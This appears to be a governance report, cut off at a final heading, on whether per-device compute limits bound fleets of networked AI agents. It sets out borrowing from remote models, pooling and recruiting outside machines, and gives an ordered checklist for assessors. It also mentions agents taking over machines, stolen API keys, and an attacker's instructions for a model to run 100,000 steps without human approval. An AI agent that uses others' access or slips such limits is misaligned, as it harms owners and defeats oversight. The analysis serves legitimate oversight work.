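# Can limits on each device's computing power bound what a networked fleet of AI agents can do?

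## What a per-device limit is and what it would have to prevent

A per-device limit is a cap on the processing speed, memory or connections of a single machine that runs artificial intelligence (AI). A small computer can run only a small AI model, and small models are generally less capable than large ones, so a regulator or company might hope to keep the AI on each phone, robot, camera or workstation harmless by keeping the device small. But these machines seldom work alone. Many now run agents, which are AI models placed in a loop with tools so that they can take actions as well as answer questions, and the agents can send one another messages. Devices connected in this way form a fleet, and limiting each device does not necessarily limit what the fleet can do.

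### What an agent needs from its hardware

A language model is a very large collection of learned numbers, called weights, and instructions for doing arithmetic on them. Engineers count that arithmetic in FLOP, single operations on decimal numbers, and rate chips in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares a total in FLOP to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP/s corresponds to the car's speed. Training, which sets the weights, takes an enormous number of FLOP. Inference, or running the finished model, takes far fewer for each request. The usual reference point for speed is Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second.

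An agent's speed is usually limited by memory rather than arithmetic, though. A model produces its output one token at a time (a token is a fragment of text about as long as a short word), and for every token the chip has to fetch weights from memory again. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, describe this stage as inherently limited by memory. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, calculate the most tokens a device can write each second by dividing its memory bandwidth (the gigabytes its memory delivers in a second) by the size of the weights. A model with 8 billion weights, stored at four bits apiece, takes up 4 GB. A flagship phone's memory delivers about 77 GB a second, so the phone can write at most 19 tokens a second, even with ten times the arithmetic capacity. Real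 rates are somewhat lower because the chip must also reread a stored record of the conversation so far.

The table applies the division to four pieces of hardware, each handling one conversation at a time. The figures come from Patel and Singh, NVIDIA's description of its Jetson Thor robot computer, and Yuan and Long's *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026). The last column is for DeepSeek-R1, a freely downloadable model with 671 billion weights that needs about 400 GB of memory even at four bits per weight.

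| Hardware | Memory | Bandwidth | 8-billion model (4 GB) | 70-billion model (35 GB) | Holds DeepSeek-R1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship phone | under 10 GB | 77 GB/s | 19 tokens/s | does not fit | no |
| Jetson Thor | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 68 tokens/s | 8 tokens/s | no |
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s | 838 tokens/s | 96 tokens/s | no |
| Skymizer HTX-301 card, eight chips | 512 GB | 819 GB/s | 205 tokens/s | 23 tokens/s | yes |

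A device whose accelerator memory (the fast memory attached to the AI chip) is too small for a model can still keep the weights on disk and read them as needed. Most large open models make this easier because they are mixtures of experts, meaning that their weights are divided into many blocks and each token needs only a few of them. Suram (2026), in *Cacheable by Design?*, tried this on a gaming PC with a 235-billion-parameter model that took up 134 GB. The graphics memory delivered 448 GB a second, the ordinary system memory 50 and the disk 2.4. Graphics and system memory together could hold only about 40 GB, so most of the weights had to come from the disk. Each token needed about 12 GB of weights. The PC generated 0.13 tokens a second from a cold start and 0.44 once warm. A usable ten tokens a second would have required 120 GB a second, fifty times what the disk could supply.

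Later attempts have increased model size more than speed. Li (2026), in *DeepInfer-Mac*, ran a model with nearly 750 billion weights on a MacBook Air with 24 GB of memory, at 0.21 to 0.72 tokens a second. With a prompt of 3,764 tokens, the first token of the answer took 309 seconds to appear. *Cascadia* (2026) reports 0.105 tokens a second for Kimi K2.6, whose weights fill about 553 GB, on a server with 133 GB of memory. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) relayed a report of a model with 397 billion weights running on an iPhone at 0.6 tokens a second.

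A memory limit slows a device down a great deal, but it does not rule out any particular model as long as the disk is large enough, because a model can run without fitting in memory. At Li's rates, a laptop writes between 18,000 and 62,000 tokens a day. An agent that reads long files and works through dozens of steps is close to useless at that pace, but someone who wants one good page of a thousand tokens can have it in 25 to 90 minutes.

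The last requirement is a network link, which has its own bandwidth and a latency, the time one message takes to arrive. A thousand tokens of text take up only a few kilobytes, so a link much too slow for video can carry questions to a bigger computer and bring back the answers. Splitting a single model between several machines requires a better link. Ma and Patterson point out that even inside a data centre, the chips sharing a model exchange small messages very often, so latency matters more than bandwidth.

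### Limits from physics and limits by rule

Most devices already have limited computing power, for reasons unrelated to AI safety. *Onboard AI* (Miller and Lohn, 2023), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined which vision models could run on drones, satellites and cars without outside help. The main constraints were weight and battery life. The largest version of YOLOv7, a program that finds objects in images, reached about 57 per cent precision on a standard test, but it ran on graphics boards that a small drone can neither lift nor power. The smallest version, which needs a sixtieth of the calculations, could run on a small drone but scored 38.7 per cent. A satellite the size of a briefcase had too little power for ordinary vision processors, so its one model only detected whether a picture contained clouds. Power is limited even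 in cars, and Tesla designed its self-driving chip to draw just 100 watts because safety rules keep the computer off the main battery.

A physical limit, such as a battery's capacity, needs no inspector to enforce it, but engineers constantly work to loosen it, and they succeed. Miller and Lohn wrote in 2023 that even the smallest of Meta's LLaMA models, at about 7 billion weights, exhausted the capacity of many data-centre chips. NVIDIA's robot computer runs a model ten times that size while drawing at most 130 watts. The research organisation Epoch AI found, on data up to August 2025, that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that developers often tune small models to the tests, so the true lag may be longer. Either way, devices can do more each year under a fixed limit.

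Miller and Lohn also deliberately left out help from nearby servers and work shared between devices. That was the right choice for a study of what runs on board, but it means their results describe a device on its own and are not evidence about a connected fleet.

A per-device limit can cap speed, memory size, memory bandwidth or connections. A current example for single chips is a US Bureau of Industry and Security export rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Under it, chips going to China can qualify for case-by-case licences if their "total processing performance" is under 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is under 6,500 GB a second. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the think tank IAPS, explains that the performance score measures how fast a chip computes, and the bandwidth figure measures how fast it moves data to and from memory.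 The score is trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, and 21,000 is about a third higher than the score of one H100. Applicants must also report the chip's memory size and the bandwidth of its links to other chips, but the rule caps neither.

The rule serves trade and national security, and its ceilings are far above the computing power of any phone. It is relevant here because it adds other restrictions to those ceilings. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, and the buyer must screen the people who use the chips remotely. A cap on each chip alone would not have limited how many chips were shipped or who could use them remotely.

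The effect of a limit depends heavily on which quantity it covers. The Skymizer card in the table performs about 29 trillion 16-bit operations a second, some 3 per cent of an H100, and Yuan and Long put its price at about $19,000. A seemingly strict speed limit of a tenth of an H100 would still allow this card, which can hold all of DeepSeek-R1 in memory. Yuan and Long are arguing for this design, so their cost comparisons need some caution, but the memory size is a plain specification. A memory limit would rule out the card, but devices could still run the model slowly by reading it from disk. Limiting connections would affect a fleet most directly, but it is also the surest way to make the devices less useful.

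A per-device limit differs from two other kinds of limit that sound similar. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold on the total FLOP used to train a model, which stays the same whatever machine the model runs on. Proposals to register any cluster above sixteen H100s apply to a group of chips. Whether special hardware could enforce a limit from within a device is part of the question of how long the limit lasts.

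### Alone, together and within reach

A specification sheet describes what one device can do alone. An assessor of a fleet also needs to know what its devices can do together and what computing resources they can reach, including every computer that will do work for them. Devices can exceed what their specification sheets describe in three ways.

Pooling means combining the fleet's own devices on one job. Four Jetson Thors have 512 GB of memory between them, enough to hold the DeepSeek-R1 model, which none of them can hold alone. Whether they could run it at a useful speed depends on the links between them, but pooling is a practical possibility. *Cascadia* describes software that can spread a model's layers across a fleet's devices.

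Borrowing means having a larger computer outside the fleet do the work, either by sending a question to a model that runs there or by handing over part of a computation. Patel and Singh describe this as the normal division of labour for phones, where a small model on the device handles quick or private tasks and a cloud model handles the hard ones. They cite Apple's products as an example.

Recruiting means adding machines from outside the fleet. Their owners may have rented them out or volunteered them, or may not know the machines are being used.

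A per-device limit affects pooling, borrowing and recruiting very differently. It hinders pooling somewhat, since halving what each device may do roughly doubles the number of devices a job takes. It does almost nothing to prevent borrowing, because a phone with a hundredth of its original computing power still gets equally good answers from a remote model. Recruiting can make a strict limit look worse than a loose one, because tightening the limit inside the fleet makes an unrestricted machine outside it more valuable.

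### What "bounded" has to refer to

Saying that a fleet is bounded means little without specifying a task, a deadline and a scale. The laptop that reads its model from disk can write a page by the evening, but it is too slow to hold a conversation, let alone a thousand of them. Whether its limit works depends on which of these the limit was meant to prevent.

Suppose a per-device limit must prevent a fleet from training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, within months. The relevant quantity is the total FLOP the fleet can perform in that time. Patel and Singh list a public estimate of about 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, by now an old model. One device as fast as an H100, running nonstop at its full rated speed, would need some 320 years to perform that many, but a thousand such devices would need four months. Real fleets would take longer because they lose much of their speed to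 the network. A fleet's computing power depends on the speed of each device multiplied by the number of devices, and a per-device limit caps only the speed. The FLOP needed for a given capability also falls as algorithms improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that algorithmic progress has the same effect as doubling the training budget about every nine months.

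Preventing a fleet from running a frontier model differs from preventing it from training one, because someone else has already done the training. Memory and bandwidth matter for running the model, and the deadline for a result may be seconds or a day. Scale alone can determine what is acceptable, since one slow copy of a strong model may be tolerable when ten thousand fast ones are not. If the devices can use a model hosted elsewhere, limits on their own hardware no longer matter, because a single permitted connection to a company that sells access to a frontier model is enough.

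A per-device limit has its best chance of working when the aim is to stop a fleet from acting fast in the physical world. Miller and Lohn judged it unworkable to run a self-driving car's models in a distant data centre, because the delay is too long for the road. Whatever reacts in a fraction of a second has to run on board or very close by. But this applies to only part of what a robot does. NVIDIA separates the control of a humanoid's movements, where delay is critical, from high-level reasoning, where longer processing times are acceptable. A remote model could therefore choose the goal and leave the on-board chip to carry it out. Quick reactions also don't require a large model. NVIDIA reports that two models of about 3 billion weights began to answer in well under 200 milliseconds on its robot computer, with sixteen requests running at once. A ceiling low enough to prevent fast action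 would probably also stop the robot from doing its ordinary work. If fast movement is the worry, a limit on the motors addresses it more directly than a limit on the chip.

### The order of the checks

Once an assessor has fixed the task, the deadline and the scale, they should start with the easiest way around the limit, because people and agents are most likely to take it and it tends to be the quickest to examine. For example, if the devices are allowed to call a frontier model over the internet, the assessor can tell that the fleet can use one without measuring the links between devices.

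1. Look for borrowing. The evidence is in network rules, accounts and contracts, and an afternoon may be enough.
2. Add up the fleet's own speed and memory. If the total falls short of the task even with no losses at all, the two checks on pooling are unnecessary.
3. Ask whether the devices could run a large model together, fast enough for the deadline.
4. Ask whether they could train one. This takes far more arithmetic than running a model, and it matters only where existing models would not serve.
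5. Find out whether many agents, each with a small model of its own, could do the task by dividing it up. No sum of FLOP settles this, so it calls for experiments, which cost more than arithmetic.
6. Ask whether the fleet could recruit. The answer depends on how skilled the agents are at getting into other machines, and so on what the earlier checks found: an agent with a strong model behind it, borrowed or pooled, is the better burglar.
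7. Ask whether the limit on the device itself holds, and for how long. How long a ceiling will last is worth knowing only once it is clear that the ceiling bounds something.

A bad result on one check does not always end the assessment. If the operator can close the route, for instance by blocking calls to outside models, the assessor records that as a condition and moves to the next check. The operator must then maintain all the recorded conditions for as long as anyone relies on the limit.

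## Check first for help from larger computers outside the fleet

An agent on a phone can send a problem to a data centre, which runs a model far too large for any phone, and then act on the answer. The quality of the answer depends on the data centre's chips, so limiting the phone's own chip has almost no effect on how well the agent reasons. The limit still matters for some physical and offline work.

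### One turn of an agent

*GoClick* (2026) describes a phone agent that pairs a small model on the device with a large commercial one, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. One pass through the agent's loop, or turn, goes like this:

1. The phone takes a screenshot and sends it to a server along with the user's request.
2. A data centre runs the large model, which works out the next step and returns a short description of the button or text field to use.
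3. The small model finds that item on the screen, and the phone taps it.
4. The app responds, and the phone takes the next screenshot.

Nearly all the arithmetic happens in the second step. The phone's model can match a description to a spot on the screen, but it can't reason in free text, so it adds nothing to the plan. If a regulator halved the speed of the phone's chip, the tap would come slightly later, but the plan would be just as good.

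The network adds little to the wait for an answer from a remote model. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*, a September 2026 page of independent measurements of a frontier model, reports 2.27 seconds to the first token at the setting with the shortest delay. The model writes 55 tokens a second at that setting, so a 200-token answer takes about six seconds. A mobile connection to a distant data centre adds a few tenths of a second.

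### How little the link has to carry

OpenAI estimates that a token is about four characters of English, and a plain character takes one byte. A model that writes 50 tokens a second produces about 200 bytes a second, so a link of 100 KB a second can carry about 500 such streams at once.

The figure of 100 KB a second comes from *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an essay on verifying international agreements. The essay suggests capping each server rack's traffic at that rate to hamper training while leaving ordinary use of models alone. It roughly estimates that a rack with the power of about 100 H100s takes in only about 20 KB of text a second, so the cap would leave room for all the text such a rack normally handles.

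The figure of 500 streams counts only what the model writes, but agents read far more than they write. *TraceLab* (2026) recorded coding agents at work, in 4,265 sessions by 43 developers according to *TokTier* (2026). In the median step, the model had about 119,000 tokens of history, received 875 new ones and wrote 214. Many agents send the whole history again with every request. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Code does this, sending an average of about 480,000 tokens per request in one company. The provider reused a stored, processed copy of the history for 99.3 per cent of those tokens, which saves computing, but the tokens still have to be sent.

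At four bytes a token, the median step in *TraceLab* sends 480 KB and receives less than 1 KB. The model takes about four seconds to write its 214 tokens, so a single busy agent would fill the 100 KB/s link. If the server stored the history and the device sent only what was new, each step would need about 3.5 KB, and the link could carry around 120 agents. If the agent's whole loop ran in the data centre, with the fleet only sending assignments and receiving results, the link could carry many more. A tight bandwidth cap can therefore greatly reduce the number of remote agents, but the size of the reduction depends on how much data the software sends over the link, which developers are free to change.

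Money usually runs out before bandwidth does. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens of history that the provider has already processed. At these prices, the median step costs about 4 cents, mostly for rereading the history. An agent writing continuously would take about 840 steps an hour and cost $33. Running 120 such agents over the slow link would cost about $4,000 an hour.

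### The forms that borrowing takes

The idea of borrowing computing power from larger machines is much older than language models. In the early 2000s computer scientists proposed "cyber foraging", in which a handheld device temporarily uses a larger computer nearby. Cloud robotics applied the same idea to robots by moving perception and planning to remote machines. Engineers still want to offload the heavy computation without making the robot's quick movements wait for the network. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites work on this goal from 2015 and 2019. Engineers now often divide the work between a large remote model and a small local one, or split a single model in two.

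An assessor will most often find calls to a commercial model, but a rented server can do the same job. Cloud companies rent out machines with data-centre chips by the hour, and a customer can load an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1 onto one. This gives the fleet a strong model without dealing with an AI company. The hosting company has a record of the paying customer but may not know what the machine is doing.

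Ordinary tools are easier to overlook. A device that runs a web search uses the search company's computers and web index. A device with access to a code-execution service can send a twenty-line program to a remote machine and have it do hours of arithmetic. Remote models can also use their own tools. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a Google model that plans a robot's tasks and can call Google Search or any function a developer defines. An assessor should therefore list every outside service that does work for the fleet, including those not sold as AI.

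### What phones and robots gain from it

In June 2026, Apple announced two models for its devices, one with 3 billion weights and one with 20 billion that uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time. Apple assigns "agentic tool use and complex reasoning" to a server model that runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud. *OpenPhone* (2025) gives a reason for this division, reporting that phone-sized models of 3 billion weights fell well below a usable standard when operating apps on their own.

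The *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025) measured how much a larger model helps a small one on 116 tasks in 20 Android apps. A model with 2 billion weights, small enough for a phone, completed 49.1 per cent of the tasks alone, and a model with 32 billion weights completed 73.3 per cent. In the combined system, the small model starts each task and checks every few steps whether it has gone wrong. If it has, it writes a short summary of the error and hands the task to the large model. The combined system completed a third more tasks than the small model alone, and 40.5 per cent of the tasks ran entirely on the phone.

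The combined system also made 42.7 per cent fewer calls to the large model than a system that used that model for every step. Handing over at random moments, with the same number of calls, gave worse results. Rationing a fleet's remote calls therefore reduces its capability by less than the cut in calls if the fleet saves them for when it is stuck.

More powerful devices gain less from using larger computers. *OpenJarvis* (2026) compared models on local machines with models in the cloud across eight sets of tasks. A local model with 122 billion weights averaged 80.3 per cent, against 83.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and its running cost per question was about 1/800 of the cloud model's price. The cost comparison excludes buying the hardware, and Anthropic has since released several stronger models. Still, a workstation that can hold 122 billion weights needs outside help much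 less than a phone that can hold 2 billion.

Robots follow the same pattern, but they also have to respond quickly. Google's *Gemini Robotics* (2025) ran the main model in the cloud, where it answered in under 160 milliseconds, and a small decoder on the robot. The time from camera image to movement command was about 250 milliseconds. Each answer contained several movements, so the robot could still carry out 50 movements a second.

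Google's 2026 system adds a separate planner. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes one model that reasons about the task, another that turns instructions into movement, and a compact version of the second for robots that can't rely on a network. Hansen and Xu report a demonstration in which the planner had a Boston Dynamics robot dog fetch a snack by calling the robot's existing functions for walking and gripping. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the compact model is competitive with larger ones on familiar tasks but limited on unfamiliar ones and on robots with many joints. A remote planner can partly make up for these limits by breaking an unfamiliar task into familiar movements.

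### Where the device's own limit still matters

The exception is a reflex, a reaction that has to come before a message could travel to the data centre and back. In *VLALagBench*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how delay affects simulated robot arms handling objects that move at 10 centimetres a second. A delay of 100 milliseconds cut the success rate from 71.5 to 40.5 per cent on one task and from 86.5 to 74 per cent on another. The target moves a centimetre in that time, so the robot acts on an outdated picture. A robot that stops to wait for each answer also loses the smooth motion that some tasks need. *Scaling VLA Serving Under Robotic Execution Constraints* (2026) describes a controller that pauses the robot when its queue of movements is empty and the next set is late.

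Even when a robot must react quickly, a remote chip can be so much faster than the robot's own that it makes up for the time data takes to travel there and back. Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026), in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, calculated the delay from camera image to movement command for a robot-control model with 2.7 billion weights. They compared Nvidia's Jetson Thor, on board the robot, with a B100, an Nvidia data-centre chip.

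| Where the model runs | Connection | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson Thor on the robot | none | 53 ms |
| B100 in a nearby server | WiFi 7 | 8 ms |
| B100 in a nearby server | 5G | 28 ms |
| B100 in a nearby server | 4G | 73 ms |
| B100 in a well-connected data centre | wired | 23 ms |
| B100 in a distant data centre | 4G | 273 ms |

The on-board chip is faster than the remote one only when the robot uses either of the two 4G connections. These figures are calculated best cases. When Jiang and colleagues checked their method against a well-optimised program on a gaming graphics card, the program reached 73 to 83 per cent of the predicted speed. The figures also assume that the network performs as specified, which it may not in a crowded warehouse. But the gap between the chips is wide, and it grows with the size of the model. A version with 17 billion weights could produce commands about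 twice a second on the Jetson Thor and 40 times a second on the B100, before any network delay. A slower chip on the robot would widen the gap further.

Splitting one model between a server and a robot works less well. Jiang and colleagues considered running the large vision-and-language part on the server and the smaller movement part on the robot. The server then has to send the robot a large set of intermediate results, which takes 44 milliseconds on WiFi 7 and 258 milliseconds on 5G. The split was always slower than running everything on the server, and usually slower than running everything on the robot.

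Peng and colleagues found a better way to divide the work. Their remote model sends the robot only slowly changing information about the task, and a small program on the robot combines the latest message with the current camera image, so the robot never waits for an answer. During training they paired old remote messages with current camera images so that the system learned to work with out-of-date messages. With one second of added network delay, a real arm picking up and placing objects succeeded in 80 per cent of trials with still objects and 70 per cent with moving ones. An earlier method failed every time. There were only ten trials per condition, but simulations showed a similar difference: with random delays of up to 40 control steps, the new method's average success rate was 73.5 per cent and the old one's was under 2. To prevent such fast reactions, a limit would have to stop even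 the small program on the robot.

The limit on each device's computing power takes full effect again when the network goes down. Without its connection, the phone in the *MAI-UI Technical Report* goes back to completing about half its tasks, and a robot has only its compact model. An assessor can test this by disconnecting the fleet and watching what it can still do. The test doesn't show how an outage would affect jobs with loose deadlines, because an agent that has until morning to write a report can lose its connection for an hour and still finish on time.

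Some jobs involve too much data to send. The delays that Jiang and colleagues calculate imply that a set of three small camera images is about 47 KB. A link of 100 KB a second could carry two sets a second, well short of the ten they treat as acceptable for controlling a robot. Stored data is a bigger obstacle. Uploading a terabyte of security footage would take almost five days over their model's 19-megabit-a-second 4G connection, and nearly four months at 100 KB a second.

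The fleet can partly avoid this by sending less data. A small model on each camera can describe what it sees in a sentence, and the remote model can read thousands of these sentences instead of the footage. The remote model can also write a search program for the devices to run on their own data. Both methods depend on how well the devices describe or search their data, so the local limit affects what information reaches the remote model. If the small model can't tell a delivery van from an ambulance, the larger one will reason from a wrong description.

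Operators sometimes choose to keep data on the device. In one trial in the *MAI-UI Technical Report*, the phone's model got stuck on a login page and was about to hand the task to a larger computer, but a privacy check found a password on the screen and blocked the handover, so the phone had to finish the task alone. The device's own ability matters again for as long as the operator keeps such a rule.

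### Control passes to whoever runs the remote model

A company that sells access to a model knows which account sent each request, and it can limit the account's requests and spending, refuse some requests, or close the account. A limit on hardware can't do this. The company's controls also affect legitimate users. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, a news article on attempts to test an Anthropic model independently, reports that the model refused 9 per cent of the questions in a well-known academic exam for AI. An older model could answer in its place. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations because Anthropic's terms required Anthropic to retain the questions.

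The abilities of a fleet that borrows outside computing power can change whenever the provider changes a policy or releases a new model. A fleet that an assessor approved in spring may be using a much stronger model by autumn, with no change to any device. The provider also sees only the requests that reach it, so if a fleet divides a job between several providers, each may see only a harmless fragment. If the fleet runs an open-weight model on a rented server, nobody reviews the requests unless the hosting company chooses to.

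Provider control also relies on each account being used by its owner. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, October 2026) describes a decoy that the security company Symantec set up to look like an unprotected AI service. The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most came from people or programs looking for usable models, trying stolen access keys or searching for exposed settings. One group sent its complete instructions for an attack, expecting a stranger's computer to do the reasoning. The instructions told the model to plan and carry out the work for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person.

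The decoy shows that many people want free access to models, but not how many real servers are open or how often such attempts succeed, since every request to a decoy fails. The appeal is clear enough from Markovic's account, in which the owner of the server or key pays the bill, the intruder stays anonymous, and the provider's usual punishment, closing the offender's account, falls on the victim.

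Infosecurity Magazine reported that attackers stole a key from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and used $600,000 in AI credits. At 4 cents a step, that sum would pay for 15 million steps of a frontier coding agent. *Windows Botnet x47.c Offers AI API Draining, 18 Attack Methods* (Mascellino, 2026), published in the same magazine, describes a cruder product that runs up a victim's bill with pointless requests. The evidence for it comes from the seller's advertisement and documents, so its claims call for caution. But the security company Qrator pointed out that anyone with a valid key could do the same, and that the damage depends on how much extra spending the account allows. Qrator recommended cancelling exposed keys, comparing bills with normal use, and capping both spending and automatic top-ups.

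Provider control still works reasonably well for a fleet whose operator uses its own accounts and wants to keep them. It is much weaker against an operator or agent willing to use someone else's access, because it then depends on how carefully thousands of unrelated owners look after their keys and servers. A contract with a provider doesn't cover a server that a stranger left open. To rule out that kind of borrowing, the operator would have to limit the fleet's outgoing traffic by restricting which addresses the devices can reach. Agents that can take over machines would add to the problem.

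If the operator controls the fleet's outside connections, a spending cap at the provider limits how much reasoning the fleet can buy from larger computers, which no limit on the devices can do. Suppose 10,000 phones share one account with a cap of $1,000 a day. At 4 cents per reasoning step, they can buy 25,000 steps a day, or 2.5 per phone. The cap doesn't control how the fleet divides those steps, so an assessor should also ask what a single agent could do with all 25,000.

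## Add up the fleet's own computing power

If an operator blocks every outside model, the fleet has only its own chips, and an assessor can add up their computing power in a few minutes. That total limits what the devices can do together, however well the software divides the work.

### The sum

A fleet's usable speed is the product of four numbers:

usable FLOP/s = number of devices × rated speed of each × share of time available × share of rated speed achieved

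Suppose a fleet has a million devices, each rated at 10 trillion FLOP/s. Each device is available 20 per cent of the time, which for a phone might mean five hours a night on the charger. While working, it reaches 30 per cent of its rated speed (its utilisation). The fleet then delivers 1,000,000 × 10^13 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 × 10^17 FLOP/s on average. Over a hundred days, or 8.64 million seconds, the total is about 5 × 10^24 FLOP if the work divides perfectly. That is about a quarter of the roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP that Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives for training GPT-4.

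In the example, availability and utilisation together remove 94 per cent of the rated speed, leaving 6 per cent. Volunteer computing, in which people lend their idle machines to scientific projects, provides a real fleet to check this against. *BOINC* (Anderson, 2019) describes the software behind most of it. About 700,000 devices were taking part, and together they averaged 93 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or 133 billion each. A new home computer of the time had a peak speed of over 3 trillion FLOP/s, so the average device delivered about 4 per cent of that. *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations* (Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues, 2021) gives a lower count for March 2020, which works out at under 2 per cent. Many of the machines were probably older and slower than a new one, so the true shares were somewhat higher. A company that owns its devices and keeps them plugged in could do much better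 than volunteers.

Memory adds up in the same way. A million phones with 8 GB each have 8 million GB between them, enough for 20,000 copies of the DeepSeek-R1 model at four bits per weight. When each phone writes text with its own small model, memory bandwidth limits the speed, so the assessor should add up tokens instead of FLOP. If each phone writes 19 tokens a second for a fifth of the time, a million phones write an average of 3.8 million tokens a second. An estimate based on their total FLOP would be about ten times as high.

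For a small fleet, adding up the computing power can be enough to rule out a large training job. Suppose a company has 500 handheld scanners, each with 4 GB of memory and a rated speed of 1 trillion FLOP/s. Running nonstop at full speed, they would perform about 4 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days. A training job of 10^24 FLOP would take over 200 times as much computation, so the assessor can skip the check on training. The check on running a large model still matters, because the scanners' combined memory of 2,000 GB could hold several copies of DeepSeek-R1.

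### How the total compares with real systems

The largest real fleet of this kind was Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move using volunteers' computers and grew greatly during the COVID-19 pandemic. Epoch AI puts its peak at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s, four times the speed of the example fleet.

That figure is generous. *Folding@Home Reaches Exascale* (Shilov, 2020) reports that the project's public total included every processor that had returned work in the past 50 days. Some of those had surely stopped by then. *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter et al., 2021) used a three-day window, assumed that every chip was an old, slow one, and estimated 1.01 × 10^18 FLOP/s from about 280,000 graphics chips and 4.8 million processor cores. Even this estimate counts the operations an ordinary processor would need to do each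 graphics chip's work, roughly twice as many as the graphics chip performs. If we count only the operations the chips perform, the same assumptions give about 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, slightly less than the example fleet.

Large AI data centres have far more computing power than the million devices in the example. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a leading one could deliver about 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s in training, assuming 30 per cent utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which AI chips perform about twice as fast as 16-bit. The largest is now SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that it has about 14 times the computing power of a Huawei site with 81,000 H100-equivalents. That makes about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or nearly 7 × 10^20 FLOP/s on the same assumptions. The million devices do the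 work of about 2,000 H100s running day and night at 30 per cent utilisation, so it would take more than 500 such fleets to match Colossus 2.

A fleet that never changes also falls further behind the frontier each year. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But the fleet's 5 × 10^24 FLOP become more useful as algorithms improve. The comparison with Colossus 2 can therefore reassure an assessor who worries about a fleet matching the newest models, but not one who worries about it reaching a fixed level of capability, such as that of a model from 2023.

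### How volunteer computing works

Volunteer projects have run fleets of other people's computers for more than 25 years, and their records show what happens to the sum in practice. The best known is SETI@home, which searched recordings from radio telescopes, mostly the one at Arecibo in Puerto Rico, for signals from other civilisations. Korpela, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *SETI@home*, look back on the project, which moved to the BOINC software in 2005. A job goes through these steps:

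1. A central server cuts the problem into work units. SETI@home cut its recordings into 256 narrow frequency bands and stretches of 107 seconds, which made units of about half a megabyte.
2. A volunteer's computer asks the server for work and downloads a unit, along with the program if it lacks the latest version. It runs the program at the lowest priority, so the owner hardly notices. On phones, BOINC waits until the battery is full and the charger is connected.
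3. The computer uploads its result. A typical SETI@home unit took about nine minutes on a graphics chip and over two hours on an ordinary processor.
4. The server gives the same unit to a second computer and accepts the result only if the two agree. If they differ, it tries a third.
5. If a computer misses its deadline, the server assumes that the result is lost and sends the unit to another machine.

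The double-checking is necessary because overheated chips make errors and some volunteers fake results to climb the project's league tables. At first it used half of SETI@home's computing power. Later the server checked only occasional results from machines with a good record, which cut that share to a few per cent. An operator who owns the whole fleet doesn't need to guard against cheating but still has to catch hardware errors.

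Volunteers also join and leave. SETI@home had 350,000 active computers in 2006 and 140,000 in 2020. Its total speed still rose from about 100 trillion to 600 trillion FLOP/s, because the average computer became about fifteen times faster. If a law had kept every computer at its 2006 speed, the total in 2020 would have been about 40 trillion FLOP/s. A per-device limit works well when a fleet's membership is stable or falling.

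Folding@home, by contrast, grew from about 30,000 active devices to over a million in less than three months, according to Zimmerman and colleagues. Folding@home's own review of 2020 reports more than 400,000 new devices in the first two weeks. To keep the total computing power constant, a regulator would have had to cut every device's speed by a factor of more than thirty over the same period. Folding@home's volunteers joined to help fight COVID-19, but botnets, which are networks of hijacked machines, grow without the owners' consent.

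These projects produced a lot of science for little money. Anderson estimates that a typical large project spent about $100,000 a year on servers and staff to get 10^15 FLOP/s, because volunteers paid for the machines and the electricity, and that the same computing power would have cost $42 million a year from Amazon's cloud. SETI@home performed about 6 × 10^23 operations in all, which the example fleet could do in 12 days. It picked out 12 billion brief signals, which its scientists narrowed down to 200 candidates for another look. None has turned out to be a message. Folding@home simulated a tenth of a second of the coronavirus's proteins in motion, while a typical study covers a few millionths of a second. The simulations showed how the virus's spike opens before it attaches to a cell, and revealed more than 50 hidden pockets where a drug might bind.

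A project like this is much easier to notice at its central servers than at the devices doing the work. TechSpot's *Folding@home project passes 2.4 ExaFLOPS, more than the top 500 supercomputers combined* reports that about 6 terabytes of results arrived every hour in April 2020, so much that staff had to spend some of their time making room on the servers instead of setting up projects. Spread over a million devices, that is 6 megabytes an hour from each, much less than streaming music uses, so an inspector watching a single home connection would have seen nothing unusual.

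### Which work divides

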